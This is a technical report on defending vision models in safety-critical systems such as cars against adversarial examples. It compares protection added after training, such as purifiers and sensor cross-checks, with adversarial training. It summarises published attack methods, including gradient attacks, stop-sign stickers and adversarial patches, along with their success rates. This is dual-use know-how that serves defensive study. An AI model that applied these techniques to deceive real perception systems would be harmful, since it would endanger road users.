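# Securing computer vision models for safety-critical use: protection added after training and robustness built in during training

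## How vision models are attacked and where a defense can sit

Computer vision models turn images into descriptions that other software can act on. Cars, for example, use them to find pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled example images. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to calculate small changes to an input that make a neural network give the wrong answer, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Engineers generally respond by adding protection around the finished model, without changing it, or by training the model itself to resist attack.

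The models discussed here are mainly image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier takes a whole image and returns a score for each category it covers. A formula usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as confidence, and the category with the highest number is the answer. An object detector handles scenes that contain many objects and returns a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a category and a confidence score. A detector can therefore mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that is not there.

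In a car, a vision model is one stage among several. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the vision system into sensing, data processing, inference and output. The output is a list of objects with their positions, velocities and class labels, which the car's path-planning software works from. If a stop sign is missing from the list, the planner gets no signal to brake unless a map or another sensor supplies one.

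An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output. NIST calls the use of such inputs against a deployed model an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model beforehand.

### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A simple example is a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In this example, those values range from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker can change each input by at most 4/255. This is a change of four levels in an image file, which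 usually stores 256 levels per color.

The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All 150,528 changes then push the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

(4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.36.

If the usual logistic formula converts the score into probabilities for two classes, a shift of 2.36 is large enough to turn 76 percent confidence in the right class into 76 percent confidence in the wrong one.

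If a coin toss decides the direction of each change and the size stays the same, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is (4/255) × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. The deliberate change is about 388 times as effective, which is the square root of the number of inputs. The attacker's advantage over random changes therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no single pixel changes by more.

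Tests with random noise reveal little about deliberate attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one deliberately may find it at once.

With a real neural network, the attacker has to calculate the right directions because they can't be read off the weights. The attacker does this with the gradient, which lists how much the model's error would rise if each input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every input by the full allowance in the direction of its gradient. It raised the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The allowance in that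 test was 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, which made the changes visible, but people could still read the digits. Later methods such as projected gradient descent repeat the step many times and pull the image back within the allowance after each step.

The linear account does not fully describe deep networks, however, because they are not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many separate linear regions between an original image and its attacked version, whereas the 2014 explanation assumes a single one. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish why trained networks are so fragile.

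### What the attacker may do and know

Nobody can defend a model against an attacker with no limits, who could replace the image or rewrite the weights. Claims about a defense therefore need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

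An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as making the model label a stop sign as a speed limit (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget, usually written as epsilon, limits how much the attacker can change the image. The worked example used an l-infinity budget, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. An l2 budget instead caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

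A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. Attackers can also train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it and use them on the real target, because such examples often carry over from one model to another.

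Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The rule comes from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only a key secret. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if they can easily replace it. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. According to NIST, the field has a history of defenses that looked good in weak tests but later failed stronger ones.

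Opinions differ on whether a white-box attacker is realistic for a car. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assume one partly because an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems and get a close copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Evidence from another field suggests that real attackers also use cruder tools. NIST reports that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimization. White-box tests are best read as a measure of the worst case, not as a forecast of what less sophisticated attackers will do.

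### From pixels to stickers

A digital attack changes an image's pixel values after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker needs access to the car's computers or data links. A physical attack alters something in the scene before the camera records it. It needs no access to the vehicle, but it is harder to carry out. Eykholt and colleagues give four reasons: distance, angle and light vary from frame to frame; a change too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record; the attacker can alter a sign but not the scenery behind it; and printers do not reproduce colors exactly.

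Their own study, published in final form in 2018, became the standard example. They used a computer to search for a sticker pattern that would make a classifier label a stop sign as Speed Limit 45. The search averaged the classifier's error over many photographs of stop signs, some taken at different distances and angles and some cropped or brightened artificially. It also penalized colors that a printer could not reproduce, and a mask confined the pattern to areas where it would look like graffiti. They then printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to a real sign.

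With one set of black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier labeled it Speed Limit 45 at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, from 5 to 40 feet. The researchers then drove toward the sign at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone on the car and checked every tenth frame. The attack worked in 84.8 percent of those frames. A second design, meant to resemble scrawled words, worked in 66.67 percent of the stationary tests.

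These figures describe a small classifier that the researchers built, though they are often repeated as if they described cars. The classifier recognized 17 kinds of American sign, with 91 percent accuracy on ordinary test images. The attack was white-box, and the researchers did not test it on an object detector. They cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped more loosely, the attack's success rate fell to 70 percent on average.

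*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon addressed that last gap, with the finding given in its title. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method worked against the YOLO detector, and another group's attack, ShapeShifter, made a different detector mislabel stop signs under physical conditions. NIST still rates detectors as the harder target because an attack has to succeed in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that leaves the sign untouched and instead puts a dotted sticker on the camera.

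Also in 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be subtle in *Adversarial Patch*. An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image but can alter that region by any amount. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The team had optimized the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker can use it without knowing the scene in advance. They suspect it works because a classifier must choose one label for the whole image, and the patch influences that choice more than any real object does. A defense built for faint changes across the whole image may not stop this attack.

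Later tests give a more mixed picture than the sticker study. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial sign-recognition systems and found that published attacks could succeed every time against certain functions of certain systems, but did much worse than expected overall. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of signs they have already detected, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign may have to hide it for the vehicle's whole approach. Undefended detectors are still weak. *AdROD* (2026) reports success rates of 72 and 76 percent for two patch attacks on an unprotected detector, and also includes a trial with a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road.

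### Measured accuracy and certificates

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. A better attack can only lower this figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) showed how loose that bound can be. It introduced AutoAttack, a test suite that runs four attacks on every image and counts the model as failing on that image if any of them succeeds. On more than 50 models from 35 published defenses, AutoAttack almost always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation, without any adaptation to the individual defenses.

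A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. *SoK* (2020), an overview of the field, explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack that keeps to the stated conditions, including attacks not yet invented.

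The true figure lies between the two bounds, which can be far apart. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The model's clean accuracy is 81.1 percent. At an l2 budget of 36/255, its certified accuracy is 69.9 percent and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 76.1 percent, a gap of about 6 points. At 108/255, the figures are 40.4 and 62.6 percent, so for about 22 percent of images AutoAttack found no successful attack but the proof method could not rule one out.

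A certificate also covers only changes within its own budget. Lai and colleagues certify a larger version of the model on 42.5 percent of images at the l2 budget of 108/255, but the same model's accuracy is only 21.0 percent under an l-infinity attack that may move each pixel value by 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so moving all of them by 8/255 makes an l2 change of about 1.74, four times what the certificate allows. A sticker on a sign exceeds the budget by even more.

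Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes is a poor match for real threats. They defend such limits as a minimum test, because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though a model that passes may still fail there.

### Two places for a defense

In this report, the base model is the vision model as it stood when its ordinary training ended. Most defenses can be sorted by whether they change the base model's weights and whether resistance to attack was a goal of the training that set those weights. An added layer is protection that goes around a base model and leaves its weights unchanged. Built-in robustness is resistance that lies in the model's own weights or architecture because the model was trained to resist attack.

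| Defense | What it does | Do the base model's weights change? | Was resistance a goal of the model's training? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier | Cleans the image before the base model receives it | No | No | Added layer |
| Attack detector | Flags suspicious inputs or outputs, so that the system can reject them or fall back on something safer | No | No | Added layer |
| Second sensor as a cross-check | Compares the camera model's objects with those from radar or lidar (laser ranging) | No | No | Added layer |
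| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks generated afresh against it as it learns | Yes, throughout training | Yes | Built-in robustness |
| Further training of a finished model | Continues training on attacked images | Yes, afterwards | Yes, but only in the later stage | In between |

A purifier may be a neural network trained to remove attacks, but it still counts as an added layer because the distinction concerns the base model. A model that resists attacks slightly better only because it is larger or had more data has neither kind of defense, since nobody added a layer or trained it to resist attacks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) similarly separates robust training from robust inference, which covers checks on a model's inputs and outputs.

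Whether a second sensor counts as protection added after training depends on where the car combines the data. Gupta and Passerone distinguish early fusion, which merges raw measurements, mid fusion, which merges the intermediate features that networks compute from them, and late fusion, which compares finished decisions. Late fusion leaves the camera model unchanged and lets the car check one sensor against the other. Early and mid fusion mix the data before the car can make that check, so an attack on the camera can spread into the shared result. Either one amounts to a new model with more inputs, which has built-in robustness only if it was trained for it.

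Adding sensors does not by itself guarantee safety. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of five fusion designs under eight kinds of disturbance to the camera image and three to the radar data. Even moderate camera disturbances caused severe performance losses, which the study links to designs that rely mainly on the camera.

Further training of a finished model is hard to classify. It puts the resistance in the weights, as built-in robustness does, but it happens after the model is finished, as with an added layer. The method in *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) is even harder to classify. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Elytra freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer calculates with W + AB and training changes only A and B. If W is 768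 by 768 and the thin dimension is 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. On traffic signs, the team reports 99.7 percent fewer trainable parameters than full retraining and accuracy gains of up to 24.09 percent on attacked images.

Under a literal reading of the first question, Elytra is an added layer, because the original weights W never change and an engineer can remove the addition. In operation, though, the network runs on altered weights trained to resist attacks, so tests of the original model no longer describe the patched one. Elytra is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the attacks used in training target the frozen base model, while an attacker who knows about the patch would target the patched model.

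This report uses "extrinsic security" and "intrinsic robustness" as descriptive labels for added layers of protection and built-in robustness. Some theoretical papers use "intrinsic robustness" more narrowly. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, credit the term to work from 2019 and define it as the highest robustness that any classifier in a given set could reach on a given task. This limit depends on the task, the perturbation budget and the set of classifiers, and is not a property of one trained model. Their estimates of the limit for CIFAR-10 were much lower than previous ones once they accounted for images whose correct label is uncertain.

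## The case for building robustness in during training

People who favor built-in robustness think adversarial examples result from what a model has learned, so they try to fix the problem during training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) saw networks' vulnerability to tiny changes in an image as a sign that they do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. On this view, a filter in front of the network may stop some attacks, but the network still recognizes stop signs by the same unreliable cues. The paper also set out the form of adversarial training that most later work builds on.

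### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training searches for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training searches for the weights that give the lowest average error after an attacker has made the most damaging change the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, L measures the error, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents the attacker choosing the change that causes the most error, and the outer minimum represents training the weights to reduce the average of that error.

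In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 256. For each image, the training program picks a random starting point within that limit, then runs seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving every pixel value by two levels per step. A pixel value of 120, for example, has to stay between 112 and 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient is positive at every step, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the program cuts back to 128.

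The program then gives the network the attacked image with its correct label and adjusts the weights to lower the error. The new weights have different weak points, so the program has to create a new attack the next time it uses the image.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies updating the weights this way. It shows that a small weight change that lowers the error on the worst attacked image also lowers the highest error any allowed attack can cause. The theorem assumes a smooth error function and an exact worst case, and neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the error on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a handful of test images, and the final errors were close together. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based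 attacks are unlikely to find a much higher error. Training a model so that its robustness can be certified requires other methods.

The attack used in training has to be strong. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and obtained resistance to single-step attacks. Some of the models did better on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack was calculated from the correct label and left a regular pattern in the image that the models learned to recognize. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step attacks with a large budget had no resistance to attacks with many steps. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar result for text classifiers, where training on a weaker attack never brought a model of any size to the target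 level of resistance.

Mądry and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the larger one classified 95.2 percent of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3 percent, and the network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8 percent. The researchers called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### Predictive but fragile features

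In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why ordinary training leaves networks open to attack. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, where x is an image and y is its label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up faint patterns invisible to people just as readily as ears or a tail, provided those patterns predict the label.

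To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network took it for a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image as that class. To a person, the images look badly mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats or trucks. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. It classified 63.3 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data. The adversarial changes were almost the only connection between the training images and their new labels, so those changes must contain patterns that also help to classify real images.

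A small part of that score could come from visible features that the changes happened to strengthen. A second version of the experiment dealt with this by relabeling images by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. A network that learned from visible features would then give wrong answers on real images, but the new network still got 43.7 percent right.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, building training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. This supports the idea that the weakness comes partly from the data, but it does not remove the need for adversarial training, because making the images requires an adversarially trained network.

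Fragile features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, another researcher built adversarial examples that do not use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who began as skeptics replicated and extended the experiments. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about interpretation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which a feature is truly useful only if it helps under several kinds of training, not just in classifiers trained on labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate internal directions for. Under either explanation, the cause would lie in what the network has learned.

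In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while a network stays more than 90 percent confident of its class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was between 10 and 20, depending on the measure. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction through the space of possible images, and almost any picture lies close to it.

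Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the diagnosis that the fault lies in the learned concept. The same measurements suggest that adversarial training is not a full cure, because even the most robust networks remained far from the figure for real photographs.

An added layer, such as a purifier, might still remove the fragile patterns before they reach the base model. But an ordinarily trained base model relies on those patterns for some of its accuracy, so removing them would probably make it less accurate too.

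### The law of robustness and model size

Another argument concerns a decision that engineers make before training starts, namely how large the network should be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in the input. They considered a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples, each made up of d numbers. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

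√(nd / p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how close the fit is. Classical theory suggests that fitting n examples takes about n parameters. With p = n, the constant is at least about √d, which is 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Bringing it down to about 1 takes nd parameters, or 3,072 times as many.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen independently of the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry: when the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match labels that are partly random. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A family of models with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance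 is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

Mądry and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in practice when small networks they trained against strong attacks gave every image the same label, although the same networks worked well after ordinary training. If the theorem carries over to real images, a carmaker that picks a small network to save computing power may be unable to make it robust, however it is trained.

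It is uncertain how far Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to real images. They compared it with experimental results for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, they replaced the number of pixels with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. This gives an estimate of roughly one to ten million parameters for a robust model. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about three million.

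"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggested that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had between 100 million and a billion. The paper presented this comparison as highly speculative, and the figure depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images would give 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

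The bound also depends on the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), and their version of the bound lacks the factor d. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), Peter recovered the original bound for data with more extreme values than isoperimetry permits, but only if the model is not too large for the number of examples. For larger models the bound weakens, and Peter constructed data for which this weakening actually occurs. The minimum model size for a Lipschitz constant near 1 then falls from about nd to about n√d.

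The theorem's condition is also necessary but not sufficient. Peter cites work showing that one simple type of network stays fragile however large it becomes. The theorem is not in itself an argument for built-in robustness over an added layer, because it applies to the whole function from image to answer. A purifier's parameters would therefore count toward the total.

### How the results have held up

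*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) describes adversarial training as the most prominent of the few defenses that remained effective as attacks improved. Many other defenses relied on gradient masking, which made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarial training usually produces a standard network with usable gradients, and it has already faced attacks that use them, so stronger attacks have tended to reduce its accuracy without eliminating it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1 percent of images correctly under a single-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps and 45.8 percent under twenty.

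The evidence for robust training has some weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a study that found gradient masking in TRADES, but only under certain training settings. TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training that balances errors on clean images against errors on attacked ones. Talluri also cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so the leaderboard figures for robust models may still fall.

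### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The leaderboard has four tracks, each with a set of images and a perturbation budget. One track uses CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

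| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy against a matched network | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
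| CIFAR-100, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

Bunzel matched 184 of the models, but 94 of the matches are proxies. Nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design, so Bunzel used a close relative. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The last column of the table leaves out the proxies, which makes little difference except on CIFAR-100. Some robust models also had extra training data, including about a quarter of those on the main CIFAR-10 track, so the loss with equal data may be larger than the table shows.

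The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 track has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, which its developers describe as a post-training enhancement, so it is not a pure example of built-in robustness. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71 percent robust accuracy for a network of the same design without that step. Training therefore seems to account for nearly all of the model's robustness.

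On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models on the leaderboard rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024. The leaderboard has no entries later than 2024.

The fragile-features argument predicts a loss of this kind, since a network prevented from using some predictive patterns has less information to work with. But the loss may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of a task where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it. Carletti and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in common image collections are far enough apart to allow such a classifier in principle.

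For a safety-critical system, this 7.6-point loss of accuracy is the most serious objection to adversarial training. It means about 76 more mistakes in every thousand images, whether or not anyone is attacking. If attacks are rare, those mistakes could do more harm than the attacks the training prevents.

### What larger training runs achieve

Supporters reply that researchers have mostly tested adversarial training on small networks and small collections of images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested larger scales by training hundreds of CIFAR-10 models of different sizes, on up to 100 million artificial images each. They fitted formulas to the results and used them to choose a better balance between model size and amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous best model, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training compute.

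The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent even with unlimited computing power. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Their best model took a little over 10^21 operations. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs, because scale alone would take too much computing power.

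Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, including some that clearly showed a different one. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, compared with an estimated 96.46 percent for people. The human test was small and its participants were not independent, but the remaining gap is about 17 points.

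In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training at web scale to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then sort images into categories it was never specifically trained on. Earlier projects had further trained a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues used attacked images from the start of training, drawn from about a billion web images. For almost nine tenths of the 5.76 billion training samples, they saved computing power by using a ninth of the final pixel count and attacks of only two steps. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

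On ImageNet, the model reached 74.8 percent accuracy on clean images and 60.0 percent under attack at a budget of 4/255. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 76.6 percent on clean images and zero under attack. The best model with later training scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 42.5 percent under attack. The difference was larger on images unlike those in ImageNet. On a test of recognizing car models, the new model got 88.0 percent right under attack, compared with 12.7 percent for the best of the others.

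This is the strongest evidence so far for starting early, and another experiment adds to it. A question-answering model built on ordinary CLIP broke down completely when the team trained it on attacked images, but the same training worked on a model built on their robust version of CLIP.

But the figures do not show that robustness now comes without a loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The new model is larger than its rivals and was trained on different data and captions, and the team did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same material for comparison. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per collection, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The benefit also varied between collections. On satellite photographs, the model got only 37.8 percent right without an attack and 5.0 percent with one.

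Scale without adversarial training helps against cruder attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models against geometric overlays, style changes and other alterations that require no knowledge of the model. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of about 13. These are separate trends, and the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Scale gives little protection when the attacker can calculate gradients, as the original CLIP's score of zero against white-box attacks shows.

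### Training compute and unforeseen attacks

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the program has to attack every image before training on it. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute. For a large model, that can make an already expensive run unaffordable.

Supporters answer that developers pay the extra cost of training only once. The finished network takes no longer to process an image than an ordinary network of the same size, which matters in a car with limited computing power and little time to react. Developers can also spend more on training to get a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size while keeping its expected performance raises the training cost by only about 10 percent.

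Adversarial training may also need less compute relative to ordinary training as models grow. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, bringing a strong attack's success rate below 10 percent took about 0.3 percent of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest. Those models classified text and were trained against attacks only after their ordinary training, so the result may not carry over to vision models trained against attacks from the start.

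The other main objection is that a model learns to resist only the attacks its designers thought of. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks further on images covered with colored geometric patterns, and the networks then handled new shapes but not new colors.

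Adversarial training can create weaknesses. Carletti and colleagues found that it makes networks depend more on color, so much that a colored frame around a picture can sharply reduce accuracy, though it would not mislead a person.

In principle the method can cover such cases, because the set S in the training goal can include any change that a program can search through, such as patches, rotations and shifts in color. Each addition requires more computation during training, and developers have to anticipate it. Talluri also discusses continual training, which teaches a robust model to resist new attacks while keeping most of its resistance to old ones, but does not guarantee protection against attacks outside the training. Therefore, when a new kind of attack appears, the developer has to retrain the model and repeat its safety tests, and cars already on the road keep the old weights until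 the update arrives.

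## The case for adding protection after training

A carmaker may be unable to retrain the vision model in its cars. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) notes that the classifiers in autonomous systems are typically proprietary, so a carmaker that buys one from a supplier may have neither its weights nor its training data. Retraining a large model can also cost too much. *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds that some developers prune a model before release, removing weights to make it smaller and faster, and that further training may then be difficult.

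New attacks may appear years after cars have left the factory. Retraining the network each time may be expensive and impractical, according to *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026). An added layer that assumes nothing about the attack may already stop it. If it doesn't, engineers can replace the layer without changing the model.

Supporters of added layers also object that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. Switching an added layer off restores the model's original accuracy. While the layer is on, however, it may blur useful detail or reject good images, which can make the whole system less accurate.

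The argument also depends on what the attacker knows. Khalili and colleagues consider a gray-box attacker more realistic than a white-box one because, they argue, a white-box attacker would need physical access to the car's computer, and anyone with that access could do more direct damage. If they are right, an added layer is more effective because the attacker doesn't know about it, although Carlini and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on that.

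### Purification

A purifier cleans each image before the base model receives it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that uses a diffusion model. Developers train this image-generating neural network by adding random noise to ordinary pictures and having it remove the noise a little at a time, until it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture. DiffPure starts from the camera's image instead of pure noise.

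It first mixes the image with noise:

x(t\*) = √α × x_a + √(1 − α) × ε.

Here x_a is the attacked image, ε is random noise, and t\* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The value of α falls from 1 at t\* = 0 to almost 0 at t\* = 1, where practically nothing of the image remains. With the usual settings for this type of model, α is about 0.90 at t\* = 0.1. The image then keeps about 95 percent of its contrast, and the noise typically shifts each pixel value by about 41 levels out of 256, about five times the maximum change of 8 levels allowed in the standard attack on CIFAR-10.

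The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps (100 steps for t\* = 0.1). Each step moves the picture closer to what the diffusion model learned from clean images. The base model then classifies the result.

The protection comes from rebuilding the image. The noise hides the attacker's faint pattern, so the diffusion model tends to fill in ordinary detail instead. Noise alone would not defeat the attack, because random changes largely cancel out and the attacker's do not.

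Too little noise leaves the pattern visible, so the diffusion model preserves it, while too much makes the model generate parts of the scene that weren't in the original. When Nguyen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a panda eating bamboo, the type of diffusion model used in DiffPure lost the bamboo stick first and eventually the recognizable panda. On a speed limit sign, the digits would probably disappear before the outline, and the purifier might replace a 30 with an equally realistic 80.

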